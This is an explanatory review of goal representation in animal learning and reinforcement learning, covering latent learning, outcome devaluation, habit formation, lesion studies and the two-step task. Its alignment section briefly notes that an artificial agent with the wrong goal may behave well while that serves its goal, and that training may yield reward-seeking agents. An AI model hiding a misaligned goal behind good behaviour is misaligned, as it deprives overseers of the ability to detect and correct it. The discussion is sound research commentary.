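# Goal representation in animal learning and its use in designing artificial agents

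## What does it mean for an agent to represent a goal?

A goal representation is an internal state that stands for a goal and steers an agent's behaviour towards it. An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as a rat, a fly or a computer program. The goal may be an outcome, a place or a direction. Psychologists look for goal representations by changing what an animal wants or knows and watching what it does next. Neuroscientists look for them in the activity of neurons, and computer scientists in the internal activity of trained networks. Observing an agent's path is not enough to establish that it represents a goal, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same path.

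A hungry rat leaves a start box, turns left at a junction and walks to a dish of food. The sentence "The rat's goal is the food" could mean at least three things.

To say that an agent represents a goal may be only to describe how its behaviour looks to an observer. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), cites evidence that people see purpose from a young age even where there is none, and suggests that a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis may have in common only that they seem purposeful to us. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a mouse is directed towards cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves. If there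 is no cheese in the maze, every path does equally well, so the definition can't distinguish aimless wandering from perfect pursuit. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may be after that piece, any piece, something yellow or an end to hunger, and each hypothesis predicts the same moves.

Alternatively, the goal is implicit in what the rat has learned to do. Finding food after turning left at this junction has given it a tendency to turn left there, but nothing in its head represents food while it walks.

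The goal may instead be a separate internal state. Something in the rat's brain represents the dish while the rat is still elsewhere, and the brain uses it to choose the rat's moves. Okasha describes a simple mechanism in which a system holds a state representing the goal, compares it with its actual state, and acts to change its actual state. He thinks goal-directed processes form a natural class only if they share something internal like this, because the same behaviour can fit many different goals. A salmon can also swim towards a home stream that has dried up, in which case no existing endpoint explains its direction.

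Rajcic and Søgaard's puzzles show that an animal's behaviour alone does not determine what its goal is. Whether something inside the animal determines it is a separate question, and an easier one to answer.

### One small maze

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. A *state* is the agent's situation, which here is the start box, the junction, or the end of either arm. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as turning left or right at the junction. *Reward* is the signal that a learning system is trained to increase. Here it is 1 for reaching the dish in the left arm and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, such as "go forward from the box and turn left at the junction". *Value* is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state or action, usually discounted for delay.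 If each step of delay multiplies reward by 0.9, the value of turning left at the junction is 1, the value of turning right is 0, and the value of going forward from the start box is 0.9.

The rat does not begin with these numbers. In *model-free learning* it builds them up from experience, without predicting what its actions lead to. After each move it corrects its stored estimate $Q$ for that move:

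$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{reward} + 0.9 \times V_{\text{next}} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $V_{\text{next}}$ is the best estimate available in the state where the rat arrives, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first successful run raises the estimate for "left at the junction" to 0.5. The estimate for leaving the start box stays at 0, because the junction's estimates were still 0 when the rat got there. On the second run the two estimates rise to 0.75 and 0.225. Value spreads back from the dish one step at a time until the rat walks briskly to the food, even though its memory contains no record that the food is in the left arm.

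In *model-based learning*, the rat stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses both to choose. When a model-based rat has eaten until it is full, it assigns less value to food, and the left turn immediately loses its appeal. A purely model-free rat that is equally full still has a value of 0.75 stored for that turn and will keep making it until further runs lower the value. Outcome devaluation, the classic laboratory test for goal-directed action, relies on this difference. The model-free rat fits the implicit reading. The model-based rat comes closer to having a separate goal state, though storing a value for each outcome does not yet commit it to pursuing any one of them.

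### Reward and goal

The word "goal" has long had two uses in the field, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. It can mean maximising total reward or something concrete, like getting to the refrigerator. In the first sense, the rat's goal is simply reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward a version of this view, the reward hypothesis, in which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Keeping "reward" for the training signal and "goal" for what the trained agent pursues avoids much confusion, because the agent may pursue something other than reward.

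Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. Nobody would notice this during training, when the cheese is yellow. But if the experimenter puts white cheese in one arm of the maze and a yellow block in the other, the mouse goes to the block, even though the reward is still with the cheese.

The relation between reward and goals in artificial agents is disputed. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward alone over the rewarded thing alone (pizza, in his example). He argues that training does not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens some computations in a network and weakens others, and this does not require the network to pursue reward itself. He limits the claim to model-free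 policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also treats agents that pursue reward as one plausible product of training. Finding out whether an agent's goal is reward requires examining the trained agent, because the definition of reward does not settle the question.

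A second gap lies between what the designer wants and what the reward function specifies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. An experimenter who wants the rat to reach food, but rewards it for turning left because the food is on the left, has made this mistake before the rat learns anything.

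### Four tests

An experimenter can use four tests to check whether an agent represents a goal in the internal-state sense. These are working criteria rather than a definition, and an agent can pass some and fail others.

1. *Readable.* From the agent's internal state alone, an observer can tell which goal it has: whether the rat is bound for the left dish or the right one, say.
2. *Distinct.* The signal does more than track the agent's present state and movement. If food on the left always means a rat running left, a neuron that fires for the run will seem to encode the goal. The experimenter needs cases where place and movement match and the goals differ.
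3. *Causal.* Changing the signal changes what the agent heads for, and in the way that the change predicts. Merely halting the behaviour proves little, since a broken leg does that too. Experiments on the fly's goal neurons meet this stricter demand.
4. *Flexible.* When the world changes, the agent finds another way to the same goal. When the outcome loses its worth, the agent stops pursuing it.

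The flexibility test comes mostly from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose two criteria Okasha reviews. Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to whether the outcome is currently a goal for the animal and to whether the action still causes that outcome. Okasha finds the causal requirement too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new links between actions and outcomes. This is a reason to treat flexibility as a matter of degree.

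Rajcic and Søgaard question whether goals can be read from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many different settings of the weights can perform the same task. This evidence is limited because the networks only sorted data points into classes, which makes it doubtful that they had goals, and because the classifier read fixed weights rather than the activity of an agent during a task. Their underlying worry still applies, though. A signal that means "cheese" in one mouse may look nothing like the signal that means "cheese" in another, so a method for reading goals that works on one animal may not transfer.

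### The thermostat

A thermostat is the standard hard case for deciding whether a device represents a goal. When someone sets the dial to 68°F, the thermostat keeps the room near that temperature, even on cold nights or with the windows open.

Suppose that the setpoint, the temperature on the dial, counts as one. Then the thermostat does surprisingly well. Anyone can read the dial. Its position is distinct from the temperature of the room and from whether the heater is running, and turning it to 60 sends the room to 60, which is as clean a causal test as biology ever offers. (A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also reaches a reliable endpoint, but it has no internal state that stands for the bottom, so there is nothing to read or turn.)

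The thermostat has little flexibility. It can respond to an open window by running the heater for longer, but it can do little else. *The Road to Wanting*, an online companion text to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, gives the example of a thermometer stuck at 67°F. The thermostat keeps running the heater because it doesn't predict the heater's effect and so can't detect when that effect is missing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) notes that the thermostat also doesn't adapt if somebody changes what the heater does. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so under the paper's definition the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. The paper says the same of a trained policy that no longer learns. The thermostat also has no internal state that can make 68°F stop being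 worth reaching.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett would deny that even a thermostat's dial represents a goal. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he describes a thermostat whose switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F. That one mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, without treating 68°F as a goal. He thinks we can legitimately speak of goals only when they unite behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers, as when an animal gets food by digging, climbing, swimming or keeping still, in response to sights, sounds and smells. If Bennett is right, the setpoint is a parameter of a reflex, and there is no goal signal to which the first three tests could apply.

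Whether a thermostat represents a goal therefore depends on how it uses its target temperature. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that learns by trial and error and might end up with the policy "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off". It would behave much like the one with the dial, but its 70 is a fixed part of the learned rule, so a new target would require new training. A dial lets the owner change the target and leave the rest alone. The dial seems to represent a goal in a thin sense, since it passes the tests for being readable, distinct and causal but mostly fails the test for being flexible. A very simple device can therefore pass three of the tests, and the interesting claims about animals need the fourth.

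### The form of a goal and its meaning

Animals and people have goals with more structure than the single number a dial can hold. Drawing on linguistics, Abel and Ho (2026) propose in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals, like sentences, have a form and a meaning. The form of "Rex chased the cat" is its words and their order, and its meaning is the event it describes, which a different sentence can also describe. A goal's form is how the agent encodes it, and its meaning is which behaviours it favours over others.

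Abel and Ho start from two properties of goals, which are that they control behaviour rationally and that they combine. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can merge the two goals and train by adding distance gradually. Goals also combine with knowledge, so a runner who learns that stretching prevents injury starts to stretch. Behaviour combines less well. Abel and Ho picture a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones, but if it merges the goals before planning, it collects all three. An agent that stored only finished routes could not merge goals in this way, which is one argument that a flexible agent should keep its goals separate from its habits of action.

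On this account, the reward numbers in reinforcement learning are the form of a goal representation. Adding them up over time, weighted by probability, gives each policy a value, and the meaning of these values is how they rank the policies from better to worse. Different numbers can produce the same ranking, so two agents with the same goal can have different internal signals.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward function, where the reward depends on the present step and not on the history before it. They considered tasks given as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if every acceptable policy earns more than every other policy. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for best. They proved that for some pairs of environment and task, no such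 Markov reward function exists. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

Another of their examples has the structure "one or the other but not both", and a maze with two junctions in a row shows why rewards can't express it. Both exits of the first junction lead to the second, and the acceptable policies are left-then-right and right-then-left. Let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the second junction, whichever way the agent turned at the first. Left-right beats left-left only if $b_R$ exceeds $b_L$, but right-left beats right-right only if $b_L$ exceeds $b_R$, so no choice of rewards can satisfy both conditions.

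Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as holding for *any* finite process, which is too strong. In a process with a single junction and two exits, a suitable reward exists whether the acceptable choice is left, right or either. The original theorem claims only that some cases have no suitable reward. Such cases are not rare, though. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no matching reward.

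One way around the limit is to include a memory of the first turn in the rat's state, so that a Markov reward can be given for alternating. Another is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this is enough to specify any set of deterministic policies. In the maze, one signal could count left turns and another right turns, with a minimum required of each. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly when one signal is enough. An agent's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth, which says roughly that adding the same experience before two possible futures scales the preference between them by a fixed factor.

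These results concern what a designer can write down, and they don't show what a trained agent will pursue. They still matter for the study of brains, because a neural signal that tracks expected reward may leave out much of what the animal is trying to do.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Whether goals are separate internal states matters in practice to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make artificial agents pursue what their designers intend. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour is poor evidence of an agent's goals. An agent that fails may lack the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal. If goals are separate internal states, developers might be able to find them before they show in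 behaviour, and perhaps change them directly. If goals are only implicit in a mass of learned tendencies, there may be no separate state to change. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that there is an internal goal to find, propose that developers instead run agents in realistic simulations and observe their behaviour.

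## How do experiments tell goal-directed action from habit?

To test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or to get food, psychologists change what the food is worth to the rat, or whether pressing still produces it, and see whether the rat keeps pressing. If the rat presses because it expects food and wants it, either change should affect how much it presses. If pressing is a habit, the lever itself triggers it, so the rat should keep pressing despite either change.

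The dispute behind these experiments dates to the 1890s, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a lever, and timed their escapes. Over repeated trials, frantic clawing and biting gave way to quick escapes, but Thorndike saw no sign that the cats understood what their actions did (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). His Law of Effect holds that a good result strengthens the link between a situation and the response the animal made in it, but that the animal doesn't learn about the result itself. Later stimulus-response theorists explained maze running in the same way. A 1908 experiment by Carr and Watson seemed to support them, because rats that knew a maze well ran into the end wall of an alley after it was shortened.

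### Latent learning

Edward Tolman thought that rats ran mazes because they expected something at the end. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze of 15 T-shaped junctions, where only one sequence of turns led to the goal box. One group found food there on every run, and a second group never did. A third group found no food until the 11th daily run. On the 12th day, these rats made as few wrong turns as the group that had always found food.

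The third group had evidently learned the layout during the days without food, and the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it is hard to explain if animals learn only what reward strengthens. The result doesn't prove that the rats ran for the sake of the food, though. As Blaisdell points out, they had eaten it in the maze, so the meal may just have strengthened the turns they had just made. But one meal would have had to strengthen many turns, and under the simple model-free rule in the previous section, a first success raises the value of only the final turn.

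The same difficulty affects another experiment from Tolman's laboratory. Rats ran to a goal box for bran mash nine times, found sunflower seeds there on the tenth run, and on the eleventh ran more slowly than rats that had only found seeds. They behaved as if disappointed, which the Law of Effect does not predict, but they too had met the new food at the end of the maze. In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman ran a better test. Their rats learned to find food in both a dark goal box and a lit one, received shocks in a dark room elsewhere, and then avoided the arm leading to the dark box. The rats combined two separate experiences, but the shocks had made darkness frightening without making the food less valuable.

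Tolman's 1948 paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" is often read as the founding text of the view that animals act on internal representations. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading imposes later psychology on the paper.

### Outcome devaluation

A better experiment changes how much a rat values a food while the rat is away from the task, then records what the rat does in the task before its actions earn that food again. Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

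Experimenters first trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not.

Then they devalued one of the foods by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. All the rats were made ill, but the experimental group acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group to the free food. The pairing took place away from the lever, so the illness could not directly weaken the habit of pressing it.

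Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it produced nothing. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. When Adams and Dickinson later let pressing earn food again, they confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The last stage, called an extinction test, is run without food. If the lever still delivered food, a rat with only a stimulus-response habit would press, taste something revolting and press less from then on. It would soon behave just like a rat that had known what was coming. Without the food, the rat has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. Because any rat presses less when food stops coming, comparison with a control group is essential.

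Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, show that a test with the outcome present can hide a difference between actions. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar solution in a single session. Half the rats received the nausea drug immediately afterwards, and the others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar, the first group performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. When the experimenters brought the sugar back, the first group soon cut down on both.

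Devaluation might also make a rat less willing to do anything in the test box. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla addressed this in 1985 by training each rat on two actions in the same box, each with a different outcome. For some rats, pressing a lever earned sugar solution and pulling a chain earned food pellets, and for others the pairing was reversed. After the experimenters devalued one outcome, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it but not on the other. A general loss of appetite, energy or interest in the box would have affected both actions.

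Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes with either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever or a different flavour. They consumed similar amounts of each, so any difference in pressing came from which flavour they had just had. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that devaluation also works in mazes, where it can help to distinguish a rat that turns left out of habit from one that is heading for the food.

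### Contingency degradation and the two criteria

Devaluation changes the worth of the outcome and leaves the action's effect alone. Contingency degradation does the reverse. The contingency between an action and an outcome is how much more likely the outcome is with the action than without it:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose a rat gets food with probability 0.05 in each second that it presses a lever, and never otherwise. Then $\Delta P$ is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free food with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a habit that depends only on presses being followed by food should survive, but a rat that presses to get food has no reason to continue.

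A drop in pressing isn't conclusive on its own, because free food also makes a rat less hungry and encourages it to stay near the food tray. Using two actions that earn different outcomes helps here too. If the free food is always pellets, a rat that tracks what each action does should cut back mainly on the action that earns pellets.

Devaluation and contingency degradation test the two criteria that Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use for goal-directed action. In the chapter *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton, Dickinson and colleagues call sensitivity to the outcome's worth the goal criterion and sensitivity to the action's effect the instrumental criterion. To meet the goal criterion, behaviour must change before the animal has experienced the new consequences of acting. This criterion is not enough by itself, because Pavlovian responses, which are reactions to a signal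 that something is coming, can also meet it. For example, a rat may approach a light that signals food and lose interest in the light once the rat is full, even though approaching has never affected whether the food arrives.

Seed and colleagues describe a lost honeybee that illustrates Okasha's objection to the instrumental criterion. The bee recognises a landmark, works out the direction and distance home, and flies a route it has never flown. A simple store of responses doesn't explain the flight, and the hive seems to be the bee's goal, but Seed and colleagues doubt that bees have any concept of cause.

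### Incentive learning

Rats often keep working for food, at least for a while, after they are no longer hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested some of them when they were not hungry, without delivering any pellets. Lack of hunger detectably reduced pressing only in rats that had eaten the pellets while not hungry, between training and test.

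Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The rat gives the pellets a value based on what eating them was like, and a change in its body does not automatically update that value. It has to eat the pellets in the new state to learn that they are less appealing. (Salt appetite, discussed later, is a partial exception.) Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and colleagues favour the account that pairing sugar with nausea sets up a hidden association, and that the rat discovers the effect only when it next tastes the sugar and finds it unpleasant. In their earlier experiments with a single pairing, only rats that had tasted the sugar again pressed less in the extinction test.

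Rescorla, by contrast, found that rats reduced the relevant action after a single pairing of the food with illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differed because the action was closer to the food in Rescorla's experiment. In the earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling was the last step. The experiment with two actions in sequence fits this explanation, because illness reduced the second action directly. In a further experiment, in which all the rats became ill, letting half of them taste the sugar again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a Pavlovian process. This complicates the interpretation of devaluation, because an animal may perform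 an action next to the food less often without using knowledge of what the action achieves.

### Does practice turn actions into habits?

The standard account is that a goal-directed system controls an action at first and a habit system gradually takes over with training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises supporting evidence from animal studies, in which moderately trained rats press a lever less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing.

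Some of the insensitivity may come from what the animals have learned about the food rather than from habit. Dickinson and colleagues found that after extended training, eating pellets while not hungry no longer reduced rats' lever pressing, which looks like a habit. But in a second experiment, they traced the effect to the rats' greater experience of eating pellets while hungry, not to their extra practice at the lever. In a third experiment, overtrained rats pressed less again after more generous re-exposure to the pellets. Their pressing still depended on what they had learned about the food, but it took more meals to change that learning.

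The amount of practice is also a poor guide to whether an action is a habit. In 1985 Dickinson proposed that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it works and how much it gets. A well-trained rat presses at a steady high rate and rarely finds out what happens when it slows down. The reward schedule also affects this correlation. On a ratio schedule, which rewards some fraction of presses, pressing twice as fast earns about twice as much. On an interval schedule, the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little and the correlation is low. De Wit and colleagues note that interval schedules do make animals less sensitive to devaluation.

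Other experiments also suggest that repetition alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule that required three presses on average. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less when they had just had alcohol than when they had just had sugar, though individual rats varied. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive by the sixth. A distinct cue may therefore do more than months of training to make an action habitual.

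### Damage to the brain

Lesion experiments give the strongest evidence that goal-directed action and habit depend on different mechanisms. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex, neighbouring areas at the front of the brain, in rats before training. Each rat then practised one response briefly and another for much longer, for different foods. They devalued a food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. Undamaged rats made the briefly practised response less often when its food was devalued, but did not reduce the other response when its food was devalued. Rats with prelimbic damage reduced neither response, and rats with infralimbic damage reduced both.

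Because the damage came before training, the rats with infralimbic damage might never have formed habits. Coutureau and Killcross therefore trained intact rats until devaluation no longer affected them, then temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex with a drug. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again, so their knowledge of the outcome had survived the long training even though it had stopped controlling their presses.

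The striatum, a deeper structure that receives input from the cortex, has a similar division. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine trained rats on interval schedules, which favour habits, then devalued the sugar by pairing it with illness. Intact rats kept pressing, as did rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the part nearer the midline. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, further out, pressed less. The following year Yin, Sean Ostlund, Knowlton and Balleine trained rats on two actions with two different outcomes, which favours goal-directed control. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum made these rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation.

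In each case, rats with lesions could still press levers, so the lesions had not simply disabled them. These results meet part of the causal test for goal representation. The stricter part requires an experimenter to change which goal the animal pursues, but lesions only add or remove sensitivity to a goal's value. Lesions also can't show how neurons encode the goal.

### Why people rarely form habits in the laboratory

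For years, the evidence that overtraining produces habits in people came from one experiment. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 16 people press keys for two snacks on a single day and 15 others over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group was less sensitive to its drop in value. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits through practice in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

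| Task | People | Practice compared | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Disconnect the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Remove one earpiece |
| Press keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Announce that some coins now lose points |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Eat one snack to fullness |
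| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Eat one snack to fullness |

In the shock experiment, people reduced their pedal presses by 74% for the wrist that was now safe and by 2% for the other, with no reliable difference between the practice groups. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses in training and the one-day group 1,897, but both adjusted to devaluation about equally well. The New York data were about four times as likely if practice had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. The noise experiment was less clear because its overall result bordered on statistical significance, but the people with the most practice did not differ reliably from those with the least.

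Task design alone doesn't seem to explain these failures. Unplugging an electrode makes it obvious what to do next, and the first three tasks always offered a choice of responses, while the classic rat experiments trained just one. But the last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely, with one available key at a time and an interval schedule, and they also failed to produce habits. More practice might still have worked, since people's everyday habits can develop over years and even 8,642 presses took only three days.

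The failures also matter for psychiatry. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, and researchers had taken this as a sign of unusually strong habits. If the amount of practice barely affects healthy people's results on these tasks, weak goal-directed control is at least as good an explanation, and de Wit and colleagues lean towards it.

Later work has not strengthened the evidence for habits in the laboratory. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a severe version of contingency degradation, in which responding prevents the reward, and this test didn't detect habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that if devaluation is too weak, people who still want the outcome will sensibly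 keep working for it, and the experimenter will wrongly count them as acting from habit. This can't explain why de Wit and colleagues found so few habits, but it casts doubt on other researchers' claims to have found them. Adjusting in an extinction test is good evidence that an animal or person is acting on an expected outcome. Failure to adjust is much weaker evidence of habit, because the outcome may have kept its appeal or the instructions may have been unclear. Six of the 43 people in the coin experiment seemed to have misunderstood their instructions.

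Some researchers hope to expose habits by making people respond before they have time to think. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation under time pressure with response remapping, in which a familiar cue calls for a new response and the experimenter looks for slips back to the old one. The two methods gave different results, but the difference is hard to interpret because each method was tested on different people and neither experiment varied the amount of practice. The paper cites evidence that habits can form in a day if people make enough responses, perhaps 1,000, but notes that researchers have no agreed standard for how much training a habit needs.

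## Can an animal act as if it had a goal without representing one?

A rat that stops pressing for devalued food in an extinction test must know something about what pressing brings, but it need not have planned or represented the food as a goal. Computer models of learning show that several simpler mechanisms can produce much of the same behaviour, and they suggest experiments to tell the mechanisms apart.

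### Two controllers

If the brain has both a model-free and a model-based controller, the two will sometimes favor different actions, such as whether to press a lever for food when a rat has just eaten its fill. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain follows whichever controller has the less uncertain estimates.

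In their theory, the prefrontal cortex handles model-based control by searching forward through a tree of possible actions and outcomes, while the dorsolateral striatum looks up stored values. Each controller estimates how good an action is and how far off that estimate might be.

Model-free and model-based controllers make errors for different reasons. Model-free learning uses experience inefficiently, so its early estimates rest on little evidence. A model-based controller uses experience better, since one new fact about a junction changes the value of every route through it. But searching a tree is laborious and inexact, and errors build up with each additional step of the search. Practice makes the model-free controller's stored values more reliable but does little to reduce search errors. The model-based controller should therefore dominate early in training and the model-free controller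 later, which is the standard account of how habits form.

The theory also explains why some actions resist becoming habits. An action that comes just before the food requires a search of only one step, so the model-based controller stays accurate enough to keep control. Animals that learn two actions for two foods get less practice with each, which also delays the shift to habit.

One weakness of the theory is that it explains an effect of practice that de Wit and colleagues could not find in people. Another theory predicts the same effect. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), deliberation takes time in which the animal could be earning food, so it is worthwhile only when it is likely to improve the choice enough to make up for the lost time. A simulated rat built on this principle learned to press a lever and then enter the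 food magazine. When the food's value fell from 1 to −1, the rat adjusted its behavior after moderate training but not after long training. A shift from goal-directed action to habit therefore can't show which rule the brain uses to choose between controllers.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives an experimenter one brief test per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that separates the two kinds of learning trial after trial.

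Seventeen people each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. They began each trial by choosing between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30%, and the other did the opposite. (The colours here are for illustration.) On the screen they reached, they chose between two more symbols, each of which paid money with its own probability. These probabilities drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

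Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, which usually leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick left again, because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner instead raises its estimate of blue's value. If that estimate rises by 10 pence, the value of the right symbol rises by 7 pence, because it leads to blue 70% of the time, and the value of the left symbol rises by only 3. The model-based learner therefore becomes more likely to switch to the right symbol.

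People's choices showed both model-free and model-based learning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. The effect of reward was reliable in 14 of the 17 people, and the model-based pattern was reliable in 10. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

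Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, tracks reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an agent gets or newly expects and what it had expected before. Brain scans during the two-step task showed that this signal also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This was a surprise because researchers had treated the signal as the mark of a purely model-free system. The result makes the idea of two separate, competing controllers look too simple. The scans measured blood oxygen, however, so they can't establish whether the model-based part came from dopamine neurons or from some other input to the striatum.

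The task seems to measure something related to goal-directed action. In both experiments in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), people who had learned in a more model-based way were later more sensitive to devaluation.

### How each strategy can look like the other

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a model-free learner can imitate model-based choice if it treats the last trial as a cue. It needs a table with only four entries, for a win on pink, a loss on pink, a win on blue and a loss on blue, and it can learn by trial and error which symbol to pick after each. After a win on blue, it picks the symbol that usually leads to blue, as a planner would, but it never predicts where the symbol leads. Learning the table takes a lot of practice, so this strategy is more likely to explain the choices of animals that train for months than those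 of people who play 201 trials.

Misunderstood instructions cause the opposite error. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that people who plan with a wrong model of the task can look partly model-free. Someone might believe that one of the first two symbols lowers the chance of reward on whichever screen follows. When Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task more fully, with a story to make sense of its rules, people's choices looked almost entirely model-based.

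How often people make model-based choices may also depend on how much those choices increase their reward. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original task gave people little incentive to be model-based. So the 61% figure is not a fixed property of human learning, and it may not accurately describe even the people in that experiment.

Other evidence better supports model-free learning in people. Someone who plans a whole sequence of actions, such as "left, then right", and carries it out without further thought can also look model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports two experiments that distinguished such planning from model-free learning and found evidence of both.

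### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, is a compromise between storing finished values and searching a tree. The agent stores a prediction of how often it will visit each future state, starting from the present one, with later visits given less weight.

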